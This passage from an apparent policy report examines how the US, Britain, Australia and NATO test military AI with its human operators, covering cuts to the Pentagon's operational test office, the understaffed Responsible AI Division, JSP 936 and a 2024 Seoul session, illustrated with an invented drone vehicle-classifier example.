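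Suppose the classifier's contract requires 90% accuracy and a label within half a second, and the system meets both requirements. Operational testers might still find that crews on a night shift stop checking labels after four hours, or that headquarters treats every label as confirmed. In either case, a commander would be right to refuse the system until the shifts or the reporting rules changed.

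The department's manual on AI requires these tests for the systems it covers, and each service's testers carry them out. The operational test office oversees the larger and more sensitive programmes. Breaking Defense's *Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns* (2026) notes that the office reports on them to Congress every year. These reports give lawmakers a view of a programme that does not come from the people running it.

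### The cuts to the operational test office

On 27 May 2025, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the office to eliminate functions that were redundant or not required by law. The order cut the office's authorised civilian posts from 126 to 30, when 106 were filled. Hegseth wrote that an internal review had identified functions that did not "support operational agility or resource efficiency", and projected savings of $300 million a year. He presented the change as a way to get the best systems to troops faster.

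That rationale has some merit, because a large oversight office can duplicate work that the services already do, and GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026) found that the reorganisation streamlined some processes. But the projected saving counts only what the department expects to stop spending, without subtracting the cost of repairing faults that a larger office might have found before fielding.

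The office has regained some staff. Defense News' *Pentagon's push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (2026) reports that it was back to 45 posts by September 2025, and it still had 45 in January 2026. By January, the cyber programme had nine of its original ten posts, but the land warfare area, which would probably oversee an Army drone, had only five of its original 19.

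The office's workload also shrank, but by less. Its oversight list fell from 265 programmes in fiscal 2024 to 173 in fiscal 2025. Some programmes had finished testing, some had merged or ended, and the office decided that others no longer needed its oversight. The load per civilian still rose by about half, from 2.5 programmes for each of the 106 civilians in post before the order to 3.8 for each of the 45 posts after the partial recovery. These ratios are rough, because the staff include administrators and the figures leave out military personnel.

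GAO interviewed action officers, who assess individual programmes. They said they had been given more programmes, programmes outside their expertise, or both, and they feared that systems would reach troops with undocumented shortfalls. A work stoppage on a support contract also disrupted access to test data for about two months, and the loss of secure workspace made classified programmes harder to oversee. The officers may dwell on the losses because their office had just lost most of its posts, but the staffing figures support their accounts, and GAO concluded that the cuts limit the depth and breadth of the office's oversight.

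The action officers also told GAO they were worried that the services could avoid some operational and live-fire tests by using the "middle tier" of acquisition, a faster route for prototyping and fielding. As of February 2026, the office oversaw 15 of about 110 active middle-tier efforts, according to Defense News, although Congress had given it $10.6 million in fiscal 2024 to expand that work. The office may never review AI programmes that take this route.

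### What the cuts mean for human evaluation

Nobody has shown that the cuts reduced the testing of how personnel work with AI. GAO reported on staff, programmes and data, but did not separate human factors or AI from the rest of the office's work. It also did not identify a system that had reached troops with an undetected problem.

There are reasons to expect some effect. Action officers were worried about shortfalls in several areas, including "suitability", which in defence testing conventionally covers human factors and training as well as reliability and maintenance. An officer with more programmes has less time to ask whether a test will use ordinary crews. An officer working outside their own field may not know that when people are required to use a system, a log of how often they rely on it is meaningless.

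DOT&E may also have lost staff with AI expertise. Its 2023 plans, set out in slides, included work on evaluating the operational and ethical performance of AI systems. The 2025 reorganisation abolished two directorates, one of which handled strategic initiatives, policy and emerging technologies. That directorate seems likely to have been responsible for this work, but some of its staff may have moved to other parts of the office, and the public figures do not show how many AI specialists it had.

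Hegseth's order also ended the office's contractor support within seven days. The Institute for Defense Analyses, which developed the TOAST questionnaire and the team measures for defence testers, provides the office with analysts and manages its test data repository. If the institute's human factors researchers had to stop work, the office would have lost the people best placed to explain the questionnaire and team measures, but GAO does not report which analysts the stoppage affected.

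The number of tests with operators may hardly have changed, because the services still run them. The clearest loss is outside scrutiny. If the Army tested the drone's classifier with a golden crew in open ground, an experienced action officer could have objected before the test. With fewer such officers, the Army is more likely to get a good result from a bad test without realizing it.

The office may already have better evidence. Congress gave it 60 days from the fiscal 2026 spending law to report on how the reorganisation had affected testing, but it had not done so by May 2026. In June it was still analysing its workforce and workload. A useful report would include how many test plans the office sent back for having unrealistic users, both before and after the cuts.

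### Where the connection fails

Even a fully staffed test office would face problems that began earlier in a programme. The most common is probably that programmes evaluate users late, through a survey. MeriTalk reported that GAO found in December 2025 that the department's testing policies for major and middle-tier programmes, which account for most weapons spending, largely omitted early involvement of testers and continuous user feedback. Policies for software and urgent purchases were better. GAO described the department's test organisations as reactive and argued that they could help speed up delivery by informing programmes earlier.

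Suppose the drone's operators first see the finished screen two months before the operational test. Most of them write in a questionnaire that the labels are confusing. The contractor would charge for a new screen and need six months to build it. The programme manager has a delivery date to meet and adds a page to the manual instead, warning operators about the labels. The survey was accurate, but it came too late to get the screen changed, and many operators won't read the warning.

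Another failure occurs when different teams keep incompatible records. The model's developers may log each image by number, while the human factors team logs each operator's actions by time of day. Unless someone can match the two logs, nobody can tell whether operators accepted the wrong labels. Both teams might report good results, such as 90% accuracy and 90% acceptance, without noticing that most of the labels operators rejected were correct. A shared clock, an identifier for each vehicle and a record of the model's version would easily solve most of this if someone asks for them before the first test.

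The Department of Defense recommends a planning table that lists a programme's main decisions and the test data each one needs. If the decision to approve the drone for use over towns had an entry for accuracy but none for operators' knowledge of the missing labels, a reviewer could notice the omission. The table would help only if the person filling it in counted operators' beliefs as data.

Vendors' closed models can also leave testers without information they need. Standard contract language on "data" may not cover the images used to train and test a model, and standard language on "software" may not cover the model itself. The usual federal purchasing rules also presume that the government will generally not pay for data. Testers who have only the finished product can still count accepted labels and question operators. But they may not know which vehicles were rare in the training images,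 so they cannot easily choose the cases most likely to mislead a crew. They may also miss an update and unknowingly combine results from two versions.

Vendors have legitimate reasons to protect their data and designs, and full access would cost the government money. Narrower rights would still help human evaluation considerably: access to the list of labels, a summary of the training data, confidence scores and logs, and notice of every update. The department advises testers to explain the value of access early, before the contract terms are final.

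All these repairs require someone with authority over several organisations. In 2023, the National Academies committee found that nobody below the Secretary of the Air Force and the chiefs of the Air and Space Forces had the authority to change AI testing across the Department of the Air Force. Since 2022, the commander of the 96th Operations Group had also served as the department's chief of AI test and operations. The committee welcomed the appointment but thought the post was too weak for the scale of change it wanted.

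The committee recommended a "champion" for AI testing, a general or senior civilian executive with delegated authority, money and staff. The champion would need experience in AI and testing, including extensive experience of human systems integration. The committee did not propose adding the job to the duties of the department's chief data and AI officer, because the job needs specialised knowledge of testing. As a precedent, it cited the Air Force's response to a study of experimentation. The chief of staff, General Mark Welsh, put General Ellen Pawlikowski in charge of the effort, and she set up a group to carry it out.

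A champion could require shared logs, put human factors specialists on programmes from the start and write standard contract terms for access to models. These steps would address the divisions between teams more directly than another guidebook would. But the champion would work for the same leaders who want new systems in service quickly, and would have no authority over the Army's drone. The post could improve the Air Force's own tests but would not replace an outside office that can tell Congress when a test was poor.

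## Staff, money and authority for ethical use

The Pentagon already has a small team responsible for ethical use of AI across the department, the CDAO's Responsible AI Division. Oliverio (2026) reports in *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions* that the division had filled only three of its ten authorised posts as of February 2026. The figure comes from GAO's October audit, which also found that much of the Responsible AI programme was unfinished.

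### From five principles to 64 lines of effort

Defense Secretary Mark Esper adopted the department's ethical principles for AI in February 2020, on the advice of the Defense Innovation Board. The board had consulted leading AI experts for 15 months, according to the Department of Defense's *DOD Adopts Ethical Principles for Artificial Intelligence*.

Each of the five principles has a one-sentence definition, which the Department of Defense (2021) repeated in a memo the following year. "Responsible" means personnel use appropriate judgment and care and remain responsible for the AI they develop, deploy and use. "Equitable" means the department takes deliberate steps against unintended bias. "Traceable" means the relevant people understand the technology, and its methods and data sources are open to audit. A "reliable" system has explicit, well-defined uses, and the department tests it within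 those uses throughout its life. A "governable" system can detect and avoid unintended consequences, and people can switch it off if it misbehaves.

For the vehicle classifier on the Army's reconnaissance drone, "reliable" would mean stating in advance whether it is meant to be used over towns. "Equitable" also applies, because if most of the training images came from one region, the classifier would be more likely to mistake civilians' buses in other regions for military vehicles.

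The principles cover AI of any scale, including business software, so they apply to an office assistant built on generative AI, which neither the weapons directive nor the operational testing manual currently covers. Like the weapons directive, though, the principles set no pass marks.

The 2021 memo, which Deputy Secretary Kathleen Hicks issued on 26 May, set out six "foundational tenets" for putting the principles into practice:

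- Governance: set up oversight and accountability in each service and agency and across the department.
- Warfighter trust: train users, and test systems in ways that include their feedback.
- Product and acquisition lifecycle: manage ethical risks through systems engineering for as long as the department is acquiring a system.
- Requirements validation: write Responsible AI into the official requirements for AI systems.
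- Ecosystem: work with universities, industry, other agencies and allies.
- Workforce: recruit, train and keep people who can do this work.

Of the six, warfighter trust has the most to do with how people use a system. The others mostly concern the organisation around it.

Hicks also created the Responsible AI Working Council. Its members were colonels or civilians of equivalent rank from the armed services, the Joint Staff, Special Operations Command and the Pentagon's main offices, including the operational test office. She gave the council 150 days to finish a plan. The department published the plan, the *Responsible AI Strategy and Implementation Pathway*, in June 2022, about eight months after the deadline. It contains 64 "lines of effort", each linked to a tenet and assigned to an organisation.

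### Who writes the guidance and who pays for it

Under the plan, the CDAO writes guidance and policy for the whole department. The services and agencies, which the Pentagon calls components, carry out most of it and have to find the people, expertise and money. CDAO officials described this to GAO as a "federated" approach.

Suppose the CDAO advises every programme to check whether operators know their system's limits. The Army's drone office would still need someone to write the questions, a day with several crews, and money for both. If its budget were already committed, the office would have to drop something else or skip the check.

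The CDAO offers programmes a Responsible AI Toolkit to help them find and track ethical risks, but using it is voluntary. Its web page *Responsible AI* lists questions for organisations to ask themselves, such as "Is there a clear line of accountability for AI-generated outputs and decisions?" These questions would be useful to a conscientious manager, but answering "no" to all of them would not break any rule.

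CDAO officials told GAO that having components hire or designate a Responsible AI lead was one of the first lines of effort to be completed. Designating a lead is much easier than building a review process, because a component can give the title to someone who already has a full-time job. The number of leads is therefore a poor measure of how much work they do.

For years, the CDAO's authority was also unclear. Hicks wanted a charter for the office by 1 June 2022. The DoD Inspector General's *Evaluation of the Effectiveness of the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office’s ...* (2024) found that officials were still drafting it two years later. It also found more than 60 official documents that still named as their owner one of the four organisations merged to create the CDAO. The draft charter and an accompanying instruction dealt with only six of these documents. The CDAO and the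 department's chief information officer also disagreed about what counted as "digital infrastructure", and both worried that their responsibilities overlapped.

The inspectors examined strategy and policy documents, so their findings are not evidence that any system was unsafe or unethical. But unclear authority makes guidance easier to ignore. For example, an official in the Army's drone office could reasonably have asked whether a request came from the office in charge or one that no longer existed.

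The Department of Defense's charter, *Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Officer* (2024), sets out the office's responsibilities, relationships and authorities. The department issued it on 18 November 2024, four days after the inspectors' report. Less than nine months later, the department's leaders ordered a review of the charter.

### What GAO found in 2026

*Pentagon Responsible AI* (2026), a Bot Mutiny blog post about the GAO audit, reports that a 2023 memo authorised ten Responsible AI positions at the CDAO, including one for an AI ethicist. CDAO officials told the auditors they were unlikely to fill the vacancies or add staff during a restructuring.

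The CDAO's work on ethical use extends beyond the division's three staff. Its Policy Branch compares AI use cases with existing policy to find gaps and risks, and its Capabilities and Development Branch plans to collect lessons from the Responsible AI tools. Still, CDAO officials knew of 378 AI use cases across the department in February 2026 and thought the true number was higher. There were 126 known use cases for each filled post in the division, and there would be about 38 per post if all ten were filled.

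In April 2026, nearly four years after the department published the plan, CDAO records listed 29 of its 64 lines of effort as incomplete. The other 35 make up about 55% of the total, but this probably overstates how much of the work the department has done. An easy line of effort, such as designating a lead, counts as much as a hard one, and components tend to finish the easy ones first.

The working council did not meet between late 2024 and August 2025. CDAO officials blamed competing work, including a generative AI toolkit and, according to EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Uneven Oversight Across 10 Pentagon AI Use Cases* (2026), a government-wide effort on AI risk management. These projects may have done more for ethical use than another council meeting would have.

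But officials from four components told GAO that they had run into problems during the gap that collaboration could have helped with. Joint Staff officials had trouble coordinating work under the 2022 plan. Air Force officials, who were building their own oversight structure, struggled to find out what other components did. The council might not have solved these problems, but sharing such information was one of its main purposes.

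Hicks's memo set the council's membership and deadlines but not how often it should meet. The council has resumed meetings but still has no charter setting out its roles, responsibilities or schedule, and GAO warned that the council could lapse again.

GAO also surveyed ten components about one AI use case each. The components were the Army, Navy, Air Force, Space Force, Marine Corps, Special Operations Command, Cyber Command, the Defense Intelligence Agency, the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency and the Defense Threat Reduction Agency. The use cases included automatic target recognition and agentic AI.

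| Answer about the selected use case | Components, out of 10 |
| --- | --- |
| Had taken at least one step on the governance tenet | 10 |
| Had set up oversight bodies in guidance, or begun to | 9 |
| Had taken steps to set up oversight activities in guidance | 7 |
| Expected continuous monitoring of the system's outputs after deployment | 7 (the other 3 did not know) |
| Had identified operational risks | 6 (the other 4 had not) |
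| Had no requirements that matched the Responsible AI tenets | 4 |

Nine of the ten components had set up oversight bodies or begun to, but four had not identified any operational risks. At least three must therefore have set up oversight bodies, or begun to, without having identified any such risks. Some of their systems may have been low-risk, and some of the bodies may not have started work.

The four components with no matching requirements are harder to interpret, because a contract might require 90% accuracy and a manual override without using the words "Responsible AI", and the respondent might not have counted these as a match.

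GAO cautions that the survey cannot be generalised to the whole department. Ten cases are fewer than 3% of the 378, and one target recognition project is weak evidence about the Army's other uses of AI. The survey can show that problems exist, but not how common they are. The Marine Corps, for example, reported that the Responsible AI tools were not available in the classified environment, where some of the most sensitive work happens. The Air Force reported a lack of transparency about the data, algorithms or characteristics of suppliers' proprietary models.

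GAO recommended that the CDAO write a charter for the council and address the division's workforce needs. The CDAO could meet those needs without hiring seven people, by moving work or staff between its branches. The department agreed with both recommendations by email, but GAO still listed them as open in late October, with no completion date. GAO also suggested that Congress consider ordering the department to act on earlier recommendations about AI collaboration and the AI workforce, which were still open in May 2026.

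### The 2025 move and its effect on hiring

Part of the restructuring dates from 14 August 2025, when Deputy Secretary Steve Feinberg moved the CDAO under the Under Secretary for Research and Engineering, Emil Michael. Feinberg's memo gave Michael's organisation "authority, direction, and control" of the office, according to DefenseScoop's *Feinberg orders major shakeup in Pentagon’s AI enterprise*. It also gave Michael three months to recommend changes to the CDAO's charter.

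This was the second big change in the reporting line in four years. In 2018, the department placed the CDAO's predecessor, the Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, under its chief information officer. When Hicks created the CDAO in December 2021, she had it report directly to the deputy secretary. She later said this change was meant to produce an "empowered" office. The Congressional Research Service's *Realignment of DOD's Chief Digital and AI Officer (CDAO)* (2025) calls Feinberg's decision "an effective demotion".

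Feinberg wanted the move to bring research closer to operational use, streamline management, settle who would look after and fund critical AI platforms in the long term, and unify AI strategy, development and implementation. The CDAO (2025) added that the change would speed up AI adoption across the department, but none of these reasons concerns ethical use.

Supporters of the move have a reasonable case. Mike Brown says in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *What to Watch as Pentagon Implements AI, Innovation Reforms* that the Pentagon had created several innovation offices, including one he used to head, that "lacked a clear focus". Andrew Mapes, the CDAO's acting deputy, says in Federal News Network's *AI & Data Exchange 2026* (2026) that the move has helped the office concentrate on delivering AI.

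Retired Lieutenant General Jack Shanahan, who ran the Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, disagrees. In Breaking Defense's *Pentagon moves AI office under R&D, raising fears it’s ‘demoting AI’* (2025), he argues that moving the office signals to the force that AI "isn't a priority". Michael Horowitz, a former Pentagon policy official, also thinks the move is risky, because the department has been slow to spread AI and may still need a powerful central office.

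This argument is almost entirely about which structure would spread AI faster, and the effect on ethical use may be quite different. The Responsible AI team often has to ask other organisations to spend their own money, and a request is harder to turn down when it comes from an office that reports to the deputy secretary. The CDAO's organisation chart from February 2025 shows Responsible AI as a single unit, apparently under the deputy for policy (CDAO, 2025). The team was therefore already some way down the hierarchy, and the August move put another level above it.

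The Defense Innovation Unit, which brings commercial technology into the military, used to report to the Under Secretary for Research and Engineering. According to the Congressional Research Service (CRS), senior defence officials reportedly said that this had "impeded its influence". In the fiscal 2024 defence authorisation act, Congress required the unit's director to report directly to the Secretary of Defense. CRS suggests that lawmakers could consider a similar change for the CDAO.

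The move has probably helped keep the Responsible AI posts empty, since CDAO officials themselves linked the lack of hiring to the restructuring that followed. But it cannot be the only cause of the office's staffing problems. DefenseScoop's *CDAO’s future uncertain as slew of top leaders and tech staffers depart* reports that senior leaders and technical staff were already leaving earlier in 2025. Hegseth had also frozen civilian hiring, and CDAO leaders looked for exemptions, according to DefenseScoop's *Internal email highlights how CDAO is responding to DOGE-inspired workforce reduction campaign*. A count of filled posts in July 2025 would help separate these causes. GAO's survey can't, because it closed on 14 August, the day of Feinberg's memo.

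Michael has since told DefenseScoop that he was on a "recruiting binge" for the CDAO and set aside time every week to contact candidates. If he was recruiting while the vacancies that GAO found were open, the CDAO could hire people but gave other jobs priority over Responsible AI. But the two accounts may describe different months, and technical specialists may have been easier to find than ethicists.

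### The missing budget figure

Neither the Inspector General's report nor GAO's main findings from October 2026 give a figure for Responsible AI spending. Estimates of total AI spending are vague. In a 2023 audit of the AI workforce, GAO said only that the department had invested "billions of dollars" in integrating AI into its operations.

If each post on the central team cost $300,000 a year including overheads, all ten would cost $3 million, or 0.3% of an annual AI budget of $1 billion. The three filled posts would cost $900,000. These figures would greatly understate the department's spending on ethical use, because its components do most of that work.

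The testing budget would probably pay for a trial to see whether crews can turn off the drone classifier's labels quickly. The engineering contract would cover a better off switch, a legal office would pay the lawyer who reviews the drone's missions, and the training budget would cover an hour on the classifier's limits. All four expenses support the ethical principles, but an accountant might reasonably not label any of them "Responsible AI".

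An official total could also be misleadingly high. If the department counted all AI testing as ethics work because "reliable" is one of the principles, the total would be large and could rise without any additional work on ethical questions. It would be more informative to know how much finishing the 29 incomplete lines of effort would cost and how much each responsible organisation has set aside.

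The department has also had trouble measuring its overall AI spending. An earlier GAO audit found that the department's nine AI strategies and plans did not fully describe resources and investments, according to MeriTalk. In 2024, the CDAO and the chief information officer were still developing a database to define and count AI spending.

GAO's 2023 audit found that the Department of Defense could not fully identify who belonged to its AI workforce or which jobs needed AI skills. The department had described AI work roles and identified some relevant occupations, such as computer scientist. But it had not assigned responsibility for the remaining steps, including marking the roles in personnel databases and creating a qualification programme.

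In August 2024, the department promised to mark the roles by September 2026 and to finish defining and identifying the workforce by March 2027, but it said it needed more money. A year later, it had not given GAO any further information. The databases therefore probably could not show how many people outside the CDAO work on ethical use. Even accurate codes might miss some of them, such as a lawyer who spends one day a week on AI targeting or a psychologist who tests displays of all kinds.

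### Ethics staff and researchers do different jobs

Even if the CDAO filled all ten posts, the department might not learn much more about how operators use AI. Ethics staff consider whether a use is acceptable, who is accountable for it and what safeguards it needs, while researchers who study users measure what people understand and do. An operator's false belief about the classifier concerns both groups, but the researchers would measure it and the ethics staff would consider what safeguards it calls for.

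Suppose a researcher tests 20 drone operators and finds that 12 wrongly expect the classifier to return "unknown" for a vehicle that isn't on its list. An ethicist without this result might assume that a warning in the manual had corrected the belief. But the result doesn't establish whether flying the drone over a town would be acceptable if only two of the 20 held the belief, or who should be held responsible for a mistaken attack. Those decisions depend partly on the harm an error could do and on what the law requires.

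Researchers and ethics staff could each do their job well and miss a problem that the other group would catch. Crews who perform well in a researcher's tests can still carry out an unlawful mission, and ethics staff might approve a mission because a person checks every label, without knowing how brief those checks are.

The Responsible AI Division has a broader job than its name suggests. CDAO officials told GAO that its task was to speed up adoption by building trust through assessment, testing and monitoring, while also reducing policy and regulatory barriers. It may therefore employ people who can evaluate users. But the value of seven new staff would depend on their expertise, since policy specialists would not give the department more tests with operators and psychologists would not settle who is accountable.

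### The case for putting ethics inside programmes

Some of the vacancies might matter less if ethics work belongs inside programmes. A former official told Breaking Defense that they welcomed the "mainstreaming" of AI within the department and pointed out that every service now has an AI component. The same reasoning could apply to ethics. People who work on the drone every day know its mission and can ask for an "unknown" label while it is still easy to add. A central reviewer might not see the classifier until it is almost finished. A separate ethics office might also encourage engineers to treat ethics as somebody else's job.

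Simple arithmetic supports this view. If a proper review took one person three weeks, ten people doing nothing else for 46 weeks a year could complete about 150 reviews, and three people could complete 46. Neither team could review 378 use cases annually. The 2022 plan partly reflects this argument by giving most of the work to the components.

But programmes cannot easily solve every problem themselves. If each one needs a classified version of the toolkit, having one team build it makes more sense than having dozens of programmes try. A small programme has little power to make a supplier explain its model, but standard contract terms for the whole department might require it to. The Air Force officials who wanted to learn from other components needed a working forum more than they needed another ethicist of their own.

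A sensible arrangement would have programmes do the reviews and a small central team provide the tools, contract terms and a council that meets regularly. A central team of ten might manage this, but three people and a council with no charter probably can't, especially while 29 lines of effort are unfinished.

Independence is a problem in either arrangement. An ethicist inside the drone programme would answer to a manager with a delivery date, and one at the CDAO would work for an office whose main task is to speed up adoption. Neither could easily insist on a delay. The operational test office is independent of both but has lost most of its civilian posts. A January 2026 strategy also changed what the department means by Responsible AI, so the seven people the CDAO has yet to hire might have a different job from the one authorised in 2023.

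## How Britain, Australia and NATO arrange this work

Britain has a single rulebook for most military AI, the Ministry of Defence's Joint Service Publication 936 (JSP 936), *Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence* (2024). It requires testing with users. It covers the vehicle classifier whether the Army installs it in a weapon, an unarmed drone or a planning tool, so it avoids some of the gaps between the American rules. It also covers language models in human resources software, but not common office tools such as Microsoft's Copilot when their output carries little risk.

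### What JSP 936 requires

The ministry uses "must" for compulsory actions and "should" for recommended ones. A project must identify its users and their needs, write human factors requirements with acceptance criteria, and involve users in developing and testing the system, including software updates and retrained models. A British team that retrained the drone's classifier would therefore have to involve operators again. Under the American weapons directive, the review of operators' training isn't tied to model updates.

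The acceptance criteria are also stricter than anything in the American guidance, because a team must decide in advance what counts as a pass. The drone team might require nine in ten operators to know that the classifier has no "unknown" label. But the ministry lets each project set the number, so a lenient team could choose five in ten.

Projects must also analyse how they divide tasks between people and AI, to show that humans remain accountable for the system's effects and in control of them. When planning training, they "should", rather than must, consider whether users need to calibrate their trust in the system. Independent ethics checks are also recommended rather than required, even where the ethical risk is significant. For machine learning, JSP 936 provides for a separate team to verify the model on its own dataset, but it has no equivalent provision for tests with users.

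Teams can adapt even compulsory requirements they are unable to meet, as long as they assess and manage the extra risk. JSP 912, the human factors process that military projects must follow, does not specifically address AI. The ministry described JSP 936 as in many ways "the aiming point or ideal end state" because many of the supporting tools were still in development.

A less obvious weakness is that untested safeguards can lower the level of approval a project needs. Teams rate the ethical risk of each use of AI, and the rating determines who approves it. The service or agency running the project can approve minor and moderate risks, while severe and critical ones go to one of the ministry's most senior civil servants or to ministers. Teams are meant to rate the risk as if safeguards are in place and working as intended. If the drone team lists "an operator checks every label" as a safeguard,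 the rating may fall far enough for a more junior official to approve the project before anyone has tested how well operators check.

AI from abroad has to meet the same policy. *The United Kingdom’s Military AI Ambitions Need Guardrails* (Cole and Wilkinson, 2026) describes an August 2026 agreement that lets Britain train military AI on Ukrainian battlefield data. A senior officer must be satisfied that such data complies with British policy. Operators would also need to know about the data, since images from the front line might include thousands of tanks but very few school buses.

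The ministry promised to review JSP 936 at least every two years, so a review was due by November 2026. It does not appear to have published a new version.

### Who does the work in Britain

JSP 936 does not assign user tests to a specific body, so project teams have to arrange them. They can draw on the Defence Science and Technology Laboratory (Dstl), the ministry's research agency, which has published an introduction to AI assurance. Dstl also helped create a set of cards that prompt development teams to discuss AI ethics, according to *Supporting Resources*, a page on the cards' website.

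The Defence AI Centre (DAIC) promotes AI adoption, coordinates training and develops guidance on assurance. It manages JSP 936 jointly with the Defence AI and Autonomy Unit, the ministry's AI policy team. Like the Pentagon's CDAO, it therefore both promotes AI and helps set the rules on its use.

The centre is also part of the organisation that buys equipment. The UK Ministry of Defence's *NAD Group appoints new Chief Digital and Information Officer* (August 2026) places it under an official who was due to join the National Armaments Director Group that September. The group's responsibilities include "speeding up procurement", according to the ministry's *NAD Group fully established as Deputy NAD Andy Start retires*. The group also brings in science, according to a ministry text reposted by Soldier Systems (2025), and this probably includes Dstl. If so, the researchers best placed to criticise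 a confusing display have the same boss as the people buying it.

DAIC's best-known testing project, the AI Model Arena, is a platform on which suppliers can demonstrate their models against military tasks. The UK Ministry of Defence says it can assess up to 100 models at once. That is a sensible way to narrow a large field, but nobody can test 100 classifiers with operators, so the platform may eliminate the one operators would have used best.

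Seventeen UK defence organisations, including the Army and the Oil and Pipeline Agency, have each nominated a Responsible AI Senior Officer. Every year, these officers submit a statement on whether their organisation follows the rules, backed by auditable evidence. The Ministry of Defence's *Laying the Groundwork* (2025) summarises the first set of statements and says the officers are not "developers, testers, or certifiers of AI systems". An officer can ask whether the drone team tested its operators but wouldn't normally run the test.

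The ministry said its progress was at a "formative stage". Over half of the organisations had introduced training and guidance on AI ethics, and all the statements identified a shortage of qualified people as the biggest challenge. This resembles the Pentagon's problem with unfilled posts, though the ministry did not say how many specialists it had or needed.

The pressure to move quickly has since grown. CSIS's *Redesigning UK Defense Procurement for the AI Era* (2026) reports that in April 2026 the ministry opened a "fast lane" for buying software and AI in three months, compared with a previous average of 6.5 years. Three months is enough to run a prediction test with a few crews, but probably not to recruit operators, watch them long enough to see their habits change, and then alter the product. Trials with human participants must also comply with the ministry's research rules. A team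 that wants a proper study would have to plan it before the purchase begins.

In June 2026, the British government announced the Rapid AI Delivery Taskforce, with £100 million and a direct line to the Chief of the Defence Staff, the head of the armed forces. Its job, according to the Ministry of Defence's *Rapid AI Delivery Taskforce (TF RAID)*, is to evaluate new technologies and bring the successful ones into use faster. Like the Pentagon's GenAI.mil Task Force, it is close to the users but has an interest in finding systems ready, because it judges itself by "operational advantage delivered".

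GovConExec's *UK Launches Taskforce RAID to Speed Military AI Deployment* reports that the taskforce is exempt from standard financial and procedural controls, while the UK Ministry of Defence's *New taskforce to put AI on the UK's frontline* says it will work within "strict policies and assurance processes". Both could be true if the exemptions cover spending and paperwork and JSP 936 still applies.

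### The ethics panel

Britain also has a standing panel of outsiders that publishes minutes, which the Pentagon's Responsible AI programme lacks. The Ministry of Defence set up the AI Ethics Advisory Panel in 2021, and its members include academics, industry figures and Richard Moyes of the campaign group Article 36. The panel has no power to make decisions, according to the ministry's *Ministry of Defence AI Ethics Advisory Panel*.

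In 2023, a member of the UK Ministry of Defence's AI ethics panel told a House of Lords committee that the panel had "so far" only received drafts and given feedback. She said its 90-minute discussions "did not even scratch the surface" of many issues (Drone Wars, *MoD’s AI ethics panel expert tells Lord’s Committee*, 2023). The ministry says the panel has also reviewed real case studies.

The panel is supposed to meet several times a year, but its eleventh meeting, on 3 December 2025, came ten months after its tenth. The UK Ministry of Defence's *AI Ethics Advisory Panel Minutes* (2025) record that the ministry had not yet confirmed who would chair the panel in future. Members asked to meet more often, and officials agreed to draw up a schedule.

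At that meeting, Alexander Blanchard, of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, argued that false information from a decision aid causes harm only if a person both accepts it and acts on it, so efforts to reduce the risk should focus on whether users can challenge, correct or disregard the output. Panel members similarly called for ways "for the human to disagree with the machine". They also warned that AI used well before a targeting decision can influence it without anyone noticing. For example, software that chooses which roads the drone watches affects which vehicles its operator sees.

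These are good questions to put to a programme, but the minutes record advice rather than test results. A panel could recommend a better "reject" button in a 90-minute meeting without finding out whether operators had one.

### Australia and NATO

Australia opened its Defence AI Centre in July 2024. The Australian Public Service Commission's *Supporting decision advantage with the Defence AI Centre* describes the centre's purpose as coordinating and speeding up AI adoption while enabling the Department of Defence to manage the risks. The journalist Brandon How reported in *Defence's new 'hub and spoke' AI centre* that the department had a responsible AI policy that differed from the rest of the public service's, and was still working on an AI strategy. A separate policy makes sense for an organisation that uses weapons, but it means civilian AI rules are a poor guide to what the military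 has to do.

The Defence Science and Technology Group, the research organisation of Australia's Department of Defence, would be the natural body to study operators. It is unclear what role the group currently plays in evaluating people who use AI, or whether Australian programmes must carry out such evaluations at all. The group may do this work even though the available evidence doesn't show it.

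One planned reform could make Australian evaluators more independent. From 1 July 2027, a new Defence Delivery Agency will take over buying and maintaining equipment. It will be separate from the Department of Defence and report directly to ministers, according to the department's *Meeting emerging threats* (2026). If the scientists stay in the department, they will no longer share a chain of command with the buyers. But an agency whose "sole focus" is delivery may find their advice easier to ignore.

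NATO's members buy most of their own equipment, so the alliance influences user evaluation mainly through shared research and standards. Scientists from member countries work together on the Human Factors and Medicine panel of NATO's Science and Technology Organization. The panel can produce methods that national testers might adopt, but it is unclear how much of its current work concerns operators of AI.

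NATO's Data and Artificial Intelligence Review Board is the body closest to setting a testing standard. In November 2024, the UK Ministry of Defence said that the board was developing a certification standard for responsible AI. It is unclear whether the board has finished the standard or whether certification would require tests with users. If a common standard did require them, an ally buying the British drone could reuse some of the evidence, but would still need to test its own operators if their training or language differed.

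### The 2024 Seoul session

Specialists from several of these countries had already argued that governments were testing the wrong thing. In September 2024, they led a session at a summit on responsible military AI that Britain co-hosted in Seoul. They summarised the session in *Human-centred Test and Evaluation of Military AI* (2024). The specialists were David Helmer of the Johns Hopkins University Applied Physics Laboratory in the United States, Michael Boardman of Dstl, S. Kate Conroy of Queensland University of Technology, Lieutenant Colonel Adam Hepworth of the Australian Army and Manoj Harjani of Nanyang Technological University in Singapore.

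Their central claim was that people had discussed testing algorithms extensively but testing human-machine teams much less. They gave no count of papers or programmes, so this is an informed impression, though it fits the National Academies' findings and the design of Britain's Model Arena.

Helmer and colleagues pointed out that a system whose AI is 95% reliable may do worse in practice than one whose AI is 90% reliable, if people are better at correcting the second. In an invented example, the first classifier gets 950 of 1,000 labels right. Its operators correct 5 of the 50 errors but wrongly change 19 good labels, leaving 936 right. The second classifier gets 900 right, but its clearer display helps operators correct 70 of the 100 errors, and they wrongly change 9 good labels. That leaves 961 right, so testing the classifiers without their operators would favor the one that does worse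 in use.

Helmer added that many military systems depend on a person to fix the machine's errors, but that testers generally don't check whether people do so. Testers also often overlook that a person may overrule the machine when it is right. The British risk rating assumes that safeguards work, so an approval could rest on the same untested assumption.

Better tests are hard to run because most can include only tens of people. If 30 randomly chosen operators take a test and none makes the school bus mistake, the true rate among all operators could still be almost 10%, at 95% confidence. The same result from 3,000 independent trials would lower that upper limit to about 0.1%. Simulated operators might make larger tests possible, but Helmer said nobody could yet simulate them in a validated way.

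The speakers proposed several changes:

- Define the "system" to include its users, and write requirements and measures for the combination.
- Test earlier, and test again whenever the setting or use changes, if necessary in the theatre of operations.
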